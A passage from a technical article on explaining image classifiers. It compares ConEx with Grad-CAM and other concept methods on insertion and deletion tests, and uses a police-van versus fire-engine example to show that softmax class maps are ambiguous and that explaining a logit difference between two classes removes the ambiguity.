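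ConEx beats Grad-CAM on every test, and at the last layer of a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM has the same pattern as a class activation map, so ConEx beats the class map too. But IIA comes close to ConEx without using concepts, so most of the improvement does not depend on them. On FunnyBirds, ConEx also used the birds' five removable parts as its concepts, so it started with a list of the parts that the test would remove.

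The concept weights should also give ConEx an advantage on the deletion test. ConEx sets each weight by blanking out the concept's region and measuring how far the probability of the class falls, which is nearly what the test measures.

An ablation supports this suspicion. Elisha and colleagues replaced ConEx's concept directions with those of ACE, ICE, Visual-TCAV and MCD, and kept the rest of the method. The insertion scores ranged from 56.98 to 58.16, compared with 59.21 for the full method and 54.92 for Grad-CAM. With other methods' concepts, ConEx kept 48% to 76% of its lead over Grad-CAM, so much of the benefit seems to come from how it weights and combines the maps. A run with random directions would have shown how much the concepts themselves contribute.

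None of this applies to MCD or IBD. Their maps and the remainder add up to the class activation map, so the combined map would have exactly the same insertion and deletion scores as CAM. ConEx can score better than CAM because its parts do not add up to the logit. Without this completeness relation, its map shows the object more sharply.

Elisha and colleagues also ran a deletion test on separate concepts, using 1,000 images from 100 classes. On ResNet-50, MCD scored 9.56, which was better than ACE (10.82) and ICE (11.28) but worse than ConEx (8.74). This agrees with the earlier finding that MCD's concepts are more faithful than ACE's and ICE's, but the comparison again did not include a class map.

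### Two classes are better than one

Class activation maps and concept relevance heatmaps share an ambiguity that comes from softmax. Take any vector **u** and add it to the weight vectors of all the classes. Every logit then changes by the same amount, $\mathbf{u}\cdot\bar\phi$, where $\bar\phi$ is the pooled feature vector. If $z_k$ is the original logit of class *k*, its probability becomes

$$\frac{e^{z_k+\mathbf{u}\cdot\bar\phi}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+\mathbf{u}\cdot\bar\phi}}=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

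because the common factor cancels. The network gives the same probabilities as before for every image. But each class activation map changes by $\mathbf{u}\cdot\phi_{xy}$ at every cell, and the heatmap of concept *l* changes by $\mathbf{u}\cdot\phi^{l}_{xy}$.

For example, suppose a network has only two classes, "police van" and "fire engine". Their weights for stripes and ladders are (2, −1) and (0, 1) respectively, and the biases are zero. A photograph has the features (3, 0) in its left cell and (1, 2) in its right cell. The table shows the maps for "police van", with the left cell first.

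| Added to both classes' weights | Stripes | Ladders | Class activation map | Logits: police van, fire engine | Probability of police van |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6, 2 | 0, −2 | 6, 0 | 3, 1 | 88% |
| (0, 3) | 6, 2 | 0, 4 | 6, 6 | 6, 4 | 88% |
| (−2, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, −2 | 88% |

In the second row, the ladder counts in favour of a police van. In the third, every map for the police van is blank. All three networks make identical predictions, so the maps must depend partly on something that has no effect on the output.

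Softmax training with plain gradient descent leaves the sum of all the class weight vectors unchanged, because raising one class's probability always lowers the others' by the same total. Adding weight decay, a common setting that steadily shrinks the weights, pulls this sum towards zero. When the sum is zero, each map shows what favoured the class over the average of all the classes. This comparison is sensible, but a reader who sees only the heatmap is unlikely to know about it.

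By contrast, Vielhaben and colleagues note that the network in the police van example was trained with a multi-label loss, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The size of each logit is therefore meaningful on its own, and adding **u** would change the answers.

For a softmax network, the remedy is to explain the difference between two classes' logits. We replace the class weight vector with $\mathbf{w}_a-\mathbf{w}_b$, and **u** drops out:

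$$(\mathbf{w}_a+\mathbf{u})-(\mathbf{w}_b+\mathbf{u})=\mathbf{w}_a-\mathbf{w}_b$$

The maps then average to the difference between the logits without the biases, so the completeness relation still holds. In the example, the difference in weights is (2, −2). Stripes contribute 6 and 2, ladders contribute 0 and −4, and the class map is 6 and −2, whichever vector we add. The average is 2, so the network assigns a police van $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, times the probability of a fire engine. Comparing the photograph with a baseline image, as Doumanoglou and colleagues do, does not remove the ambiguity, because both logits in that comparison belong to the same class.

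The difference also helps because IBD cannot list evidence against a class. Splitting (2, −2) with positive coefficients gives stripes as the reason to prefer "police van", and splitting the reverse, (−2, 2), gives ladders as the reason to prefer "fire engine".

The user has to choose the second class, and the maps depend on that choice. If the prediction is wrong, the natural choice is the correct class, and if it is right, the choice is usually the runner-up. Wheels might raise the logits of "police van" and "fire engine" equally and so disappear from a comparison of those two classes, but they could be the main reason the network preferred "police van" to "boathouse".
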